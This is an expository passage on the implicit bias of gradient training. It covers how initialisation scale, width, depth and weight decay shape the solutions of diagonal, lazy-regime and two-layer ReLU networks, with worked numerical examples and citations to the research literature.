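One unit of β₂ contributes twice as much to the answer as one unit of β₁. Each unit of either coefficient adds the same amount to the L1 norm, so the L1 norm is smallest when the model uses β₂ alone. The squared L2 norm grows faster as a coefficient gets larger, so it is smallest when the model uses some of both. On the new input (1, 0), the model predicts β₁, which falls from 1 to 0 as α shrinks.

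The growth of the weights also explains this result. The exponent for the second coordinate is always twice the exponent for the first. At α = 0.01, w₊₂² grows from 0.0001 to 2.49, a factor of about 25,000, while w₊₁² grows only by the square root of that factor, about 158, and reaches 0.016. At α = 10, no such gap develops because the weights need to move only from 10 to 10.05 and 9.95 to produce β₂ = 2. The model is then almost linear in its weights, which is the simplest form of the lazy regime.

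Woodworth and colleagues point out that gradient flow in this model, unlike in linear regression, does not generally end at the interpolating weights nearest to the start. For α = 0.1, the nearest interpolating weights give β of about (0.03, 2.48), whereas gradient flow gives about (0.16, 2.42). A vanishing penalty on the distance from the start would therefore lead to a different solution from no penalty, although the two solutions agree in the limits of large and small α.

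### Learning a sparse rule from few examples

Woodworth and colleagues tested how this affects generalisation. They drew inputs with d independent Gaussian coordinates and generated the answers from a rule with k non-zero coefficients, each equal to 1/√k, plus noise of variance 0.01. The perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm generalises well from on the order of k log d examples, while the one with the smallest L2 norm needs on the order of d. Ignoring constant factors, these counts are about 35 and 1,000 for d = 1,000 and k = 5.

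The largest α that kept the test error below 0.025 depended on the number of examples. When there were barely enough examples for the L1 solution to work, α had to be extremely small. With slightly more, a much larger α worked.

A very small α slows training, because the weights start close to the point where they are all zero and the gradient vanishes. In this model, the time to leave that point grows like log(1/α). Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest α that still gives good generalisation.

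### How small the start has to be

The L1 limit is harder to reach than the L2 limit. To approximate the L2 solution, α only needs to be polynomially large in the accuracy required, but Woodworth and colleagues could guarantee an approximation to the L1 solution only for an exponentially small α. This is because the slope of Q_α contains a leftover term, log b, whose size relative to 2 log(1/α) falls so slowly that halving the discrepancy requires squaring α.

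They also proved that some problems need such a small initialisation, because without it Q_α is not approximately proportional to the L1 norm for all coefficient vectors at once. For d = 1,000, their bound requires α below about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the two to agree within 10%, and below about 10⁻³⁸ for them to agree within 1%.

For a single fixed problem, the returned coefficients are often much closer to the L1 solution. Matt and Stöger prove that the distance between the two shrinks in proportion to α^(2(1−ϱ)), where ϱ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the inputs and answers. In the example above, ϱ = ½, so the distance is proportional to α and β₁ falls tenfold from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01.

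Noise in the answers slows the returned solution's approach to the L1 solution as α shrinks, because a perfect fit to noisy answers needs many more non-zero coefficients. In Matt and Stöger's simulations, with 60 examples, 300 coordinates and 5 non-zero true coefficients, ϱ was close to 1 once the answers contained noise.

### Depth, width and uneven starts

A diagonal network with D layers has coefficients βᵢ = w₊ᵢ^D − w₋ᵢ^D. Woodworth and colleagues prove that for every D ≥ 2, the network's solution still changes from the L2 solution at large α to the L1 solution at small α. The transition is much quicker from D = 3 onwards because the weights then grow faster than exponentially, so one coordinate can become large while the others have hardly moved.

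A fair comparison holds α^D fixed, here at 0.001, so that the two parts of each coefficient start at the same size at every depth. In the (1, 2) example, β₁ then ends at about 0.05 with two layers and 0.006 with three. Matt and Stöger prove that the distance to the L1 solution is proportional to α^D for D ≥ 3, whatever the value of ϱ. In a simulation with mild noise, deeper networks matched the L1 solution's accuracy from practical starting scales, whereas the two-layer network had not matched it even at α ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴. However, deeper networks take longer to escape the small start, and with three layers the time grows like 1/α instead of log(1/α).

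Increasing the width has the opposite effect, so a wide network can start with small weights and a small output and still return a dense solution. When each coordinate has many hidden units, with random incoming and outgoing weights of variance α², the products of these weights have random signs and largely cancel, so the initial coefficients have size α²√width. How readily a coefficient can change depends on the sum of the squared weights, which do not cancel and add up to about α² × width. Woodworth and colleagues show that training very wide models of this kind minimises Q with α² replaced by half of α² × width. For example, with α = 0.01 and 10,000 units per coordinate, the initial coefficients are only about 0.01, but the model behaves like the original one started at α ≈ 0.7.

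The starting weights may also differ between coordinates. At large α, these differences always affect the solution. If coordinate i starts at αcᵢ, the model minimises Σᵢ βᵢ²/cᵢ², which penalises coefficients with larger starting weights less. In the two-layer model, the differences stop affecting the solution as α goes to zero, because they change each coefficient's growth time by only a constant, while the growth time itself increases like log(1/α).

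With three or more layers, the relative sizes of the starting weights still affect the solution in the limit. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that the limiting solution minimises a weighted L1 norm, whose weights depend on those relative sizes. They describe a race in which each coefficient's starting point sets the distance it must travel, and the correlation between its input coordinate and the answers sets its speed. In the three-layer version of the example, suppose the first coordinate's weights start three times as large as the second's. Each unit of the first coefficient then adds a third as much to the norm as a unit of the second, and the limiting solution changes from (0, 2.5) to (5, 0).

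### A penalty on the factors

An L2 penalty can produce the same preference for sparse solutions. Let a coefficient be a product, θ = uv. Since (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative,

(u² + v²)/2 ≥ |uv| = |θ|

with equality when u and v have the same size. The cheapest way to produce θ therefore costs exactly |θ|, and minimising

L + (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

over the factors gives the same coefficients as minimising L + λ Σᵢ|θᵢ|. Statisticians call the second problem the lasso. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) describes this equivalence for a diagonal network with one hidden layer and weight decay. For the difference of squares the cheapest cost is |βᵢ|/2, which is again an L1 penalty.

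A vanishing penalty and a vanishing start thus lead to the same solution, (0, 2.5) in the example. The formula for the coefficients shows how they combine. An L2 penalty adds a shrinkage at rate λ to every weight, so under gradient flow

βᵢ(t) = 2α²e^(−2λt) sinh(sᵢ)

with s still in the span of the inputs. This is the earlier formula with α replaced by αe^(−λt). With λ = 0.01, a model started at α = 1 has, by time 230, nearly the coefficients of an unpenalised model started at α = 0.1. In linear regression, the penalty slowly removes what is left of the start. Here it slowly turns a large start into a small one, and the solution moves from dense to sparse while the training error stays near zero.

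Stopping training early from a small initialisation also resembles an L1 penalty. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) shows this for the average of the coefficients over training up to time t. As α goes to zero, this average minimises the lasso objective with penalty strength log(1/α)/t, provided the lasso solutions satisfy a monotonicity condition. The condition held in 76% of 1,000 small random problems, and Berthier proves an approximate version of the result for the rest. In linear regression, early stopping from zero acts like an L2 penalty instead.

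In deeper networks, an L2 penalty and a small initialisation favour different solutions. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) shows that an L2 penalty on the D factors of each coefficient θ becomes a penalty proportional to |θ|^(2/D). For D = 3 this is |θ|^(2/3), which favours sparse solutions more strongly than the L1 norm but is not convex, so training may stop at a local minimum. Without a penalty, a small initialisation still favours solutions with a small (possibly weighted) L1 norm at every depth, at least for the squared loss.

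### Matrices and low rank

Matrix factorisation replaces the list of coefficients with a matrix M = UVᵀ. A typical task is matrix completion, where the model is trained on some entries of a matrix and must fill in the rest. The equivalent of sparsity is low rank. Every matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each with rows that are all multiples of one row and a strength called a singular value. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The smallest value of (‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)/2 with UVᵀ = M is the sum of M's singular values, known as the nuclear norm. An L2 penalty on the factors therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the singular values, and it often gives low-rank matrices.

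Woodworth and colleagues trained such a model without a penalty on 60 random entries of a rank-one 10 × 10 matrix, varying α and the width. When α² × width was well below 1, training recovered the matrix and the nuclear norm was close to its smallest value. When α² × width was well above 1, the unobserved entries stayed at their initial values. This matches the transition in the diagonal model, but their proof covers only measurements that commute, and measurements of single matrix entries do not.

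The experiment cannot show whether a small initialisation minimises the nuclear norm or the rank, since the true matrix was low in both. The two differ for a 2 × 2 matrix whose first row is (1, 2) and whose second row starts with 2, with the last entry unknown. Filling in 4 gives rank one and a nuclear norm of 5. Filling in 1 gives rank two but a nuclear norm of only 4, the smallest possible. Minimising the loss with a vanishing L2 penalty on the factors therefore fills in 1.

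Without a penalty, a vanishingly small initialisation fills in the missing entry as 4. One pattern grows faster than the other, and the rank-one matrix fits all three known entries before the second pattern can become visible. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2021) that supports a more general version of this, in which gradient flow from a tiny initialisation raises the rank only as far as the data require. Berthier notes that the nuclear norm cannot describe the implicit bias of matrix factorisation. A small initialisation and a penalty therefore produce the same preference in the two-layer diagonal model, but only similar preferences for matrices.

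### Classification: the start matters until the loss is tiny

In classification, training usually minimises a loss that never reaches zero. For labels y = ±1, the exponential loss e^(−y f(x)) keeps falling as correct predictions grow in magnitude, so the coefficients grow for ever. Only their direction affects which class the model predicts. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) studies how this direction depends on α and on the final training loss ε.

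The only training example is again the input (1, 2), with the label +1. The formula βᵢ = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ) still holds, since its derivation did not depend on the loss, and at loss ε, β₁ + 2β₂ is now log(1/ε). At a loss of 10⁻⁵, β₂ is 2.0 times β₁ for α = 10, 2.7 times for α = 1, and 24 times for α = 0.1. The direction of β depends only on the ratio log(1/ε)/α², so the run with α = 1 reaches the direction that the run with α = 0.1 had at 10⁻⁵ only when its loss has fallen to 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

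Moroshko and colleagues prove the general version for large α. If log(1/ε) is much smaller than α^D, the classifier is the one with the smallest L2 norm among those that give every example a margin y f(x) of at least 1. If log(1/ε) is much larger than α^D, the L1 norm replaces the L2 norm. In between, the network minimises Q with α^D replaced by α^D/log(1/ε). The last two results require, roughly, that the same examples remain closest to the decision boundary throughout. In simulations with three training points, the solution also depended on this ratio for moderate α.

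This explains the sensitivity to the stopping point that Vardi describes for such models. For any fixed α, the initialisation stops affecting which norm is preferred if training continues forever, but that limit can be unreachable in practice. In one of these three-point problems, a two-layer network started at α = 1 came close to the L1 solution only at a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic to represent. Starting at α = 100, the network had to reach a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ before it moved noticeably away from the L2 solution. With a smaller α or more layers, the loss does not have to be as small. At ordinary initialisation scales and losses, Moroshko and colleagues found solutions that neither the L1 nor the L2 limit describes well.

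With three or more layers (D ≥ 3), even endless training may not lead to the L1 solution. The weights then approach a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that achieve the required margin. By the factor identity, this problem corresponds to a penalty on |β|^(2/D). In three-layer simulations, runs with large initial weights moved first towards the L2 solution, then towards the L1 solution, and finally towards the solution for |β|^(2/3).

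### When a preference for sparse solutions hurts

A small initialisation helps only if the true rule is sparse in the coordinates that the model uses. If the true rule in the (1, 2) example is β = (1, 2), training from a large initialisation recovers it exactly, while a model trained from α = 0.01 predicts 0.016 instead of 1 on the input (1, 0).

Noise is a problem even when the rule is sparse. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, prove that for Gaussian inputs the error of the smallest L1 fit is of order σ²/log(d/n) when d is much larger than n. This goes to zero so slowly that going from 100 to 10,000 coordinates per example only halves it. At 100 coordinates per example, the noise adds only σ²/99 to the error of the smallest L2 fit, but that fit loses 99% of the signal. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) also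 describes how sparse perfect fits preserve the signal better but are more sensitive to noise.

Even the slow improvement depends on the kind of input. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) constructs a case in which each input coordinate takes only two values and the true rule is zero. With n examples, more than 2n·2ⁿ coordinates (20,480 for ten examples) and a suitable noise distribution, the error of the fit with the smallest L1 norm can grow without limit, with probability at least one fifth.

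A norm between L1 and L2 can do better than either. For noisy answers and a sparse rule, *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (2022) proves that minimising Σᵢ|βᵢ|^p with p slightly above 1 can come within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate. An intermediate α might have a similar advantage, since Q_α also lies between the two norms, but the theorem does not cover Q_α.

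The other remedy is to give up the perfect fit. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) prove in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* that, with noisy answers, the exact L1 fit has a higher test error than one that stops just short of it, so a penalty large enough to leave some training error is better than a vanishing one. For p strictly between 1 and 2, going from a near-perfect fit to a perfect one can lower the test error despite the noise, if the rule is sparse enough and there are many more coordinates than examples. If the true coefficients are Gaussian, and so not sparse, that last step raises the test error for every p from 1 up to 2.

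Kur and colleagues also trained diagonal networks on 2,000 examples with 10,000 coordinates each, 2% of them relevant, and a little noise. The test error kept falling after the training error was already small, and it fell further when the initial weights were smaller. This late improvement shrank when more of the coordinates were relevant.

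## Theorems on wide networks: how the starting weights decide whether features are learned

Each hidden unit in a diagonal network only rescales one input coordinate, whereas each hidden unit in an ordinary network responds to a combination of inputs, which training can change. These responses are the network's features. Whether training changes them depends on the size of the starting weights, the width (the number m of units in each hidden layer) and the step size.

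### The network as a linear model around its start

For weights w close to the starting weights w(0),

f_w(x) ≈ f_w(0)(x) + ∇f(x)·(w − w(0))

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output on x changes with each weight at the start. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights, so it is linear regression with ∇f(x) in place of the input. The tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

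It records how much a step that changes the output on x′ also changes the output on x. Under gradient flow without a penalty,

df(x)/dt = −(2/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

This equation is exact if we recompute K from the current weights at every moment. In the lazy regime K hardly changes, so we can predict the whole of training from the initial K.

A large α has this effect in any D-homogeneous network, such as a ReLU network with D layers and no bias terms. The slopes ∇f are proportional to α^(D−1), so changing the output by 1 requires moving the weights a distance of order 1/α^(D−1). The slopes change at a rate proportional to α^(D−2), so this movement changes them by about 1/α, which is of order 1/α^D relative to their initial size.

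The two-layer diagonal model with a single coordinate lets us check this. Its kernel is 4(w₊² + w₋²)xx′, which starts at 8α² for the input 1. If the answer to that input is 1, fitting it takes the kernel from 800 to 800.01 for α = 10, from 8 to 8.9 for α = 1, and from 0.08 to 4.0 for α = 0.1. (At α = 10 each weight changes by 0.25%, but one grows and the other shrinks, so their effects on the kernel nearly cancel.)

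Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a general criterion for the squared loss. Training is lazy when

‖f − y‖ · ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖²

is much smaller than 1 at the start, where ∇²f measures how fast the slopes change. The error can then fall a long way before the slopes move noticeably. The criterion contains the initial error, so a large α helps only if the starting output does not grow along with it. For smooth models that start with an output of zero and can fit any set of answers, they prove that the trained model approaches its linear version as the scale grows, however long training lasts. The proof does not require a neural network or a large width.

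Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had instead reached the lazy regime by widening the network. They draw every weight with variance 1 and divide each layer's sums by the square root of the number of inputs. As the hidden layers widen, the initial kernel approaches a limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the weight variance, and it stays at that limit for any fixed training time. Each hidden unit changes less in a wider network, but together the changes still fit the data. The proof assumes a smoother nonlinearity than ReLU, though their experiments use ReLU. After 200 steps, the kernel of a four-layer network had grown visibly at width 500 but hardly at all at width 10,000.

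### Which function the fixed kernel selects

With a fixed kernel, training without a penalty ends at the interpolating weights of the linear version that lie nearest to the start, as in linear regression. For a starting function of zero, the prediction is

f∞(x) = k(x)·K⁻¹y

where k(x) lists the values K(x, xᵢ), K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and y lists the answers. This is kernel regression with a vanishing penalty.

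Suppose a very wide two-layer ReLU network has no biases and Gaussian starting weights of equal variance in both layers. It is trained on two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with the answer 1. Up to a constant factor, the kernel is 1 between each training input and itself, 0.16 between the two training inputs, and 0.91 between each of them and the new input (1, 1). The prediction on (1, 1) is therefore 2 × 0.91/1.16 ≈ 1.57. The same calculation gives 0.71 on (1, −1).

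*A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proves that training selects the same function for a broad class of regression losses. For example, training with squared error and with fourth-power error follows different paths but ends at the same function. The result does not cover the usual classification losses, which reach zero only with infinite weights.

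### What remains of the starting function

A randomly initialised network usually does not start at zero. Jacot and colleagues' formula then has a second term:

f∞(x) = k(x)·K⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)·K⁻¹f₀(X)]

where f₀ is the starting function and f₀(X) lists its values on the training inputs. The bracket is what remains of f₀ after subtracting what kernel regression would infer from those values. In the example, suppose the starting function is 0.5 on both training inputs and on (1, 1). The bracket is then 0.5 − 0.78 = −0.28, and the trained network predicts 1.28 instead of 1.57.

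This is the leftover from linear regression in another form. Zhang and colleagues prove that if f₀ is random with mean zero, the leftover adds its mean square to the expected test error. Making the starting weights tiny would shrink f₀, but it would also shrink the kernel and could take the network out of the lazy regime.

Their remedy is to train the difference of two copies of the network, (f_w − f_w′)/√2, with w and w′ equal at the start. The initial outputs cancel, but each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the kernel stays the same. The copies separate during training because their updates have opposite signs. A version that needs less computation duplicates only the units of the last hidden layer and gives the copies opposite outgoing weights. In deeper networks, this also cancels the gradients for the earlier layers at the start.

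In an experiment on Boston house price data, with 400 training examples and 100,000 hidden units, the paired network had a much smaller test error than the original. The experiment exaggerates the benefit for ordinary networks because the starting weights were five times their usual size, which makes a two-layer network's starting function about 25 times larger.

### How scale and width combine

Consider a two-layer network

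f(x) = s Σₖ aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x)

with m hidden units, a fixed multiplier s and starting weights of size α in both layers. Each unit contributes about sα² to the output. If training has to change the output by 1, the units can share the work, so each contribution changes by 1/m. Relative to its initial size, that is a change of 1/(msα²).

For m = 10,000, α = 1 and s = 1/√m, each contribution changes by about 1%. With the same α but s = 1/m, each must change by about its own size, whatever the width. Smaller starting weights can offset the width, since at this width α = 0.1 with s = 1/√m also gives msα² = 1. For s = 1, the outcome depends on α² × width, as in the wide diagonal networks of Woodworth and colleagues. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) finds the same crossover in experiments with s = c/√m, where training becomes strongly nonlinear when c√m is well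 below 1.

In Chizat and colleagues' experiments, the inputs had 100 coordinates and a network with only three hidden units generated the labels. The test error grew with the width m when the multiplier s was 1/√m, but stayed near zero when s was 1/m.

When the two layers start at different sizes, their product replaces α², but their ratio also matters. If the outgoing weights start much smaller than the incoming ones, they can grow enough to fit the data while the incoming weights, and so the features, barely change. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, prove which starting sizes make the relative change of the incoming weights go to zero as the network widens, and which make it grow without limit.

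### Standard initialisations and four ways to widen a network

The standard initialisations have a different purpose: keeping signals at a steady size. A unit with m_in inputs adds up m_in independent products, so its variance is m_in times the weight variance times the mean square of its inputs. ReLU then halves the mean square, and He initialisation compensates with a weight variance of 2/m_in. Glorot initialisation, which is older, ignores the halving. Without the halving, keeping the forward signal steady requires a weight variance of 1/m_in, and keeping the backward gradient signal steady requires 1/m_out, where m_out is the number of units in the layer. Glorot initialisation compromises on 2/(m_in + m_out). Across twenty ReLU layers of equal width, Glorot weights shrink the mean square of the signal about a millionfold, whereas He weights preserve it.

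In a two-layer network with 784 inputs and one output, widening the hidden layer from 1,000 to 100,000 units raises the deciding product from 2.3 to 23 under He initialisation, but only from 1.5 to 2.0 under Glorot. Luo and colleagues therefore place He initialisation in the lazy regime and Glorot on the boundary. Glorot stays out of the lazy regime only because its incoming weights shrink as the layer widens, which also weakens the hidden units' initial responses.

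Chizat and colleagues note that in deeper networks, independent random weights need a variance proportional to 1/m_in to avoid vanishing or exploding gradients, and that such networks become lazy as all their layers widen. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, avoid the lazy behaviour by keeping that variance between hidden layers, but starting the output weights smaller and giving each layer its own step size. They call this the maximal-update parametrisation, or μP.

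The table compares the scalings for a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights start at a size independent of m. The entries are orders of magnitude, and the step sizes apply to the effective weights, which include any multipliers.

| Scaling | Starting output weights | Step size for incoming weights | Change in a hidden unit per step | Same at m = 10,000 | Do features move as m grows? |
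|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, largest stable step | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/m^(3/2) | 0.000001 | No |
| Tangent-kernel | 1/√m | 1 | 1/√m | 0.01 | No |
| Mean-field | 1/m | m | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| μP | 1/m | m | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third, because the gradient that reaches a hidden unit is proportional to its outgoing weight. μP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling in networks with one hidden layer, and it extends the same behaviour to any depth. Its step size for the weights between hidden layers does not depend on the width.

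Yang and Hu prove that, within this family of scalings, any stable limit in which the network learns at all either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. In a limit that learns features, the network's output must also be zero at initialisation. The starting variances alone therefore do not determine the regime of a very wide network. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise describes the regime as a joint effect of the initialisation scale, the learning rate and the width.

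Whether a network learns features matters most when it learns from one task and then adapts to another. In the tangent-kernel limit, training on the first task leaves the last hidden layer essentially as it was at random initialisation. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proves the same for adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Pretraining therefore brings no benefit in that limit. Yang and Hu computed the μP limit for two such tasks, learning representations of words and classifying handwritten characters from a few examples. The μP limit performed better than both the kernel limits and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they widened.

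### Condensation: a wide network that acts like a narrow one

When msα² is far below 1, hidden units tend to line up in a few directions, which researchers call condensation. Suppose several ReLU units have incoming weights wₖ = rₖu, with the same direction u and different lengths rₖ. Together they compute

Σₖ aₖ ReLU(rₖu·x) = (Σₖ aₖrₖ) ReLU(u·x)

which a single unit could compute. A network with 10,000 units in three directions can represent no more than a network with three units, as long as the directions stay together.

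The alignment happens early, while the output is still close to zero. The error on each example is then nearly constant at −yᵢ, so the units hardly influence each other. A unit with a positive outgoing weight and direction u grows at a rate proportional to

G(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ ReLU(u·xᵢ)

and turns towards directions where G is larger. Every unit responds to the same G, which usually has only a few peaks, so many units end up at the same peak. The smaller the start, the longer they can turn before the output becomes large enough to change the errors.

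In the example with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), G peaks in the diagonal direction, halfway between them. Units that respond to both inputs turn towards the diagonal, where their weights grow at rate 1.41. Units that respond to only one input grow at a rate of at most 1, so their weights stay much smaller. From a vanishingly small start, the network therefore fits both examples with ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which predicts 2 on (1, 1) and 0 on (1, −1). The fixed kernel predicted 1.57 and 0.71. If the true rule is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the condensed network matches it exactly. If the true rule is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), the correct answers are 2 and 1, and the fixed kernel is closer on the second input.

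Luo and colleagues observed the transition in a network with 1,000 hidden units, trained on four points on a line. In the lazy regime, the units' directions hardly changed and the fitted curve was jagged. At the mean-field scaling, the curve was smooth. With still smaller starting weights, the units condensed and the curve became a chain of nearly straight segments. Condensation grew stronger as the width increased from 1,000 to 1,000,000. They prove that the weights move far relative to their starting values, but the evidence for condensation is experimental.

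Maennel and colleagues (2018) and Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied the same early alignment. In *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) map the starting scales that produce it. Networks can also condense without small starting weights. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that weight decay can later condense a network that began in the lazy regime.

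### The cost of a very small start

As in diagonal networks, very small starting weights delay training, and the delay is longer with more layers. This happens because the point where all weights are zero is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

Early alignment can also harm the final convergence. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) cites an example by Boursier and Flammarion in which this happens when each outgoing weight starts at least as large as its unit's incoming weights. If all the useful units have turned towards one peak of G, there may be none left to fit the part of the data that this direction cannot.

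### When fixed features predict better

The rich regime is better for many targets. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) considers labels that depend on only one direction of a d-dimensional input. With n training examples, the predicted test error falls as n^(−d/(3d−2)) for a fixed kernel and as n^(−(2d−1)/(3d−2)) for learned features. For d = 10, a hundred times more data reduces the error about 5-fold with a fixed kernel and 23-fold with learned features. Learned features do better because they compress the irrelevant directions, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

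Image networks did much worse in the lazy regime, but part of the gap is a failure to fit the training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Chizat and colleagues' widened convolutional networks reached 90% and 91% test accuracy with normal training, but only 62% and 57% in the lazy regime. The lazy networks reached only 61% and 55% on their training data, because their linear versions were very slow to train in some directions. Other methods with fixed features, not taken from these networks, reached 82% and 84% test accuracy.

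For smooth targets without special directions, the order reverses. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, draw random functions on the unit sphere in d dimensions and ask how fast the test error of a two-layer ReLU network falls with n. If the target is smooth enough, the error falls as n^(−β), with

β = 2d/(d − 1) for the tangent kernel, and β = (d + 2)/(d − 1) for learned features

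For d = 5 these exponents are 2.5 and 1.75, so ten times more data reduces the error about 316-fold with the fixed kernel and 56-fold with learned features. For rough targets the two exponents are equal.

The reason is that the feature-learning solution uses a limited number of ReLU units, of the same order as the number of examples, and each unit adds a sharp bend to the function. A smooth target needs a continuous spread of directions, which the fixed kernel keeps from the random start. The exponents rest on asymptotic arguments and simulations, not a full proof, and the theory represents feature learning by the solution reached as the weight penalty shrinks to zero. Petrini and colleagues found similarly sparse solutions without a penalty when the starting weights were small enough.

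The same reversal appears in some image experiments. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the fixed kernel tends to do better in fully connected networks, and feature learning in convolutional ones. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that regimes between lazy and rich can generalise best, depending on the task.

### What the limits leave open for real networks

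A limit describes a finite network only if the network is close enough to it, and networks that perform well are often far from the lazy limit. Yang and Hu stress that their result on the standard scaling is compatible with the feature learning observed at finite width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same dependence on output scale in finite networks, and cites evidence that the two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Whether a network is lazy also depends on the number of examples. According to *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, a network with barely enough weights to fit its data is never in the lazy regime, because its weights must change a lot to fit the data.

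The theorems also restrict training time. Jacot and colleagues fix the time before sending the width to infinity, and Yang and Hu fix the number of steps. One bound by Chizat and colleagues on the distance from the linear model grows with the square of the number of steps, so keeping the same guarantee for ten times as many steps requires a scale about a hundred times larger.

Many of the proofs also use gradient flow, so they leave out the effects of large steps. Yang and Hu mention a simple model in which a large learning rate takes the network out of the lazy regime after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the width. Even at a width of a million, the natural logarithm is about 14, so an ordinary training run is long enough for this to happen unless the constant of proportionality is very large.

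Much less theory exists for small starting weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still calls it a conjecture that deep networks trained from small weights favour low-complexity solutions.

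## Theorems on ReLU networks: which functions weight decay makes cheap

An L2 penalty depends on the size of the weights, but predictions depend only on the function that the weights compute. To see which functions the penalty favours, we need to find the smallest penalty among all the sets of weights that compute each function. For two-layer ReLU networks, this minimum has an exact formula.

### From the cost of weights to the cost of a function

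Take the network

f(x) = c + Σₖ aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ)

In most of the theorems, the penalty excludes the biases bₖ and c, so it equals ½ Σₖ (aₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weight by the same constant leaves the function unchanged but changes the penalty. For example, a unit with incoming weight 4 and outgoing weight 1 has a penalty of ½(16 + 1) = 8.5, while the same unit rescaled to 2 and 2 has a penalty of 4. As with the factors of a diagonal network, a unit's penalty is smallest when |aₖ| = ‖wₖ‖, and it then equals |aₖ|‖wₖ‖.

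The penalty R(f) on a function f is therefore the smallest value of Σₖ |aₖ|‖wₖ‖ among networks of any width that compute f. If we rescale every incoming vector to length 1, this sum is the L1 norm of the outgoing weights. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, use this argument to show that minimising L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² over the weights is equivalent to minimising L(f) + λR(f) over functions, provided the network has slightly more units than there are training examples.

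Rescaling can also make the weights of any non-constant function arbitrarily large. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that a vanishing penalty rules out these large-weight versions.

### One input: the total change of slope

With a single input, each unit is flat on one side of its threshold and has slope aₖwₖ on the other. It therefore changes the slope of f by |aₖ||wₖ|, which is exactly what it costs. Savarese and colleagues prove that

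R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The integral is the total change of slope, with increases and decreases both counted as positive. For a function made of straight pieces, it is the sum of the slope changes at the corners. The other term contains the slopes at the far left and far right, and it matters for functions that hardly bend. The line f(x) = x has no corners, but the network has to represent it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has a penalty of 2. Many papers add an unpenalised linear term to the network, which removes this part of the formula.

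Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Joining them with straight lines and continuing the outer lines gives a tent with slopes 1 and −1. The slope changes by 2 and the outer slopes sum to zero, so the tent's penalty is 2. Every other perfect fit has a larger penalty, because the slope must be at least 1 somewhere between the first two points and at most −1 somewhere between the last two, and any further change in slope adds to the penalty.

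A function with a zigzag between the first two points could rise with slope 3 to (0.25, 0.75), fall with slope −1 to (0.75, 0.25), rise with slope 3 to (1, 1), and then descend as before. Its three corners of size 4 give it a penalty of 12. Making the tent flat outside the interval from 0 to 2 also raises its penalty, to 4, because this adds two corners of size 1.

These penalties determine which perfect fit is best when λ is vanishingly small. A larger λ also flattens the tent. At λ = 0.1, the best function predicts 0.15, 0.7 and 0.15 at the three training inputs and has a penalty of 1.1. When λ is at least 2/9, the best function is the constant 1/3, the average of the answers.

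### When several functions tie

Often more than one function fits the data perfectly with the lowest possible penalty. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the slope has to rise from 0 to 2, either abruptly or gradually. A single corner at 1.5 gives 2 ReLU(x − 1.5), and joining the dots gives ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2). Both have a penalty of 2. On the new input 1.5, the first function predicts 0 and the second 0.5, and other functions with the same penalty predict every value in between.

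Savarese and colleagues saw such a tie in practice when they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points with a small penalty. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but computed visibly different functions.

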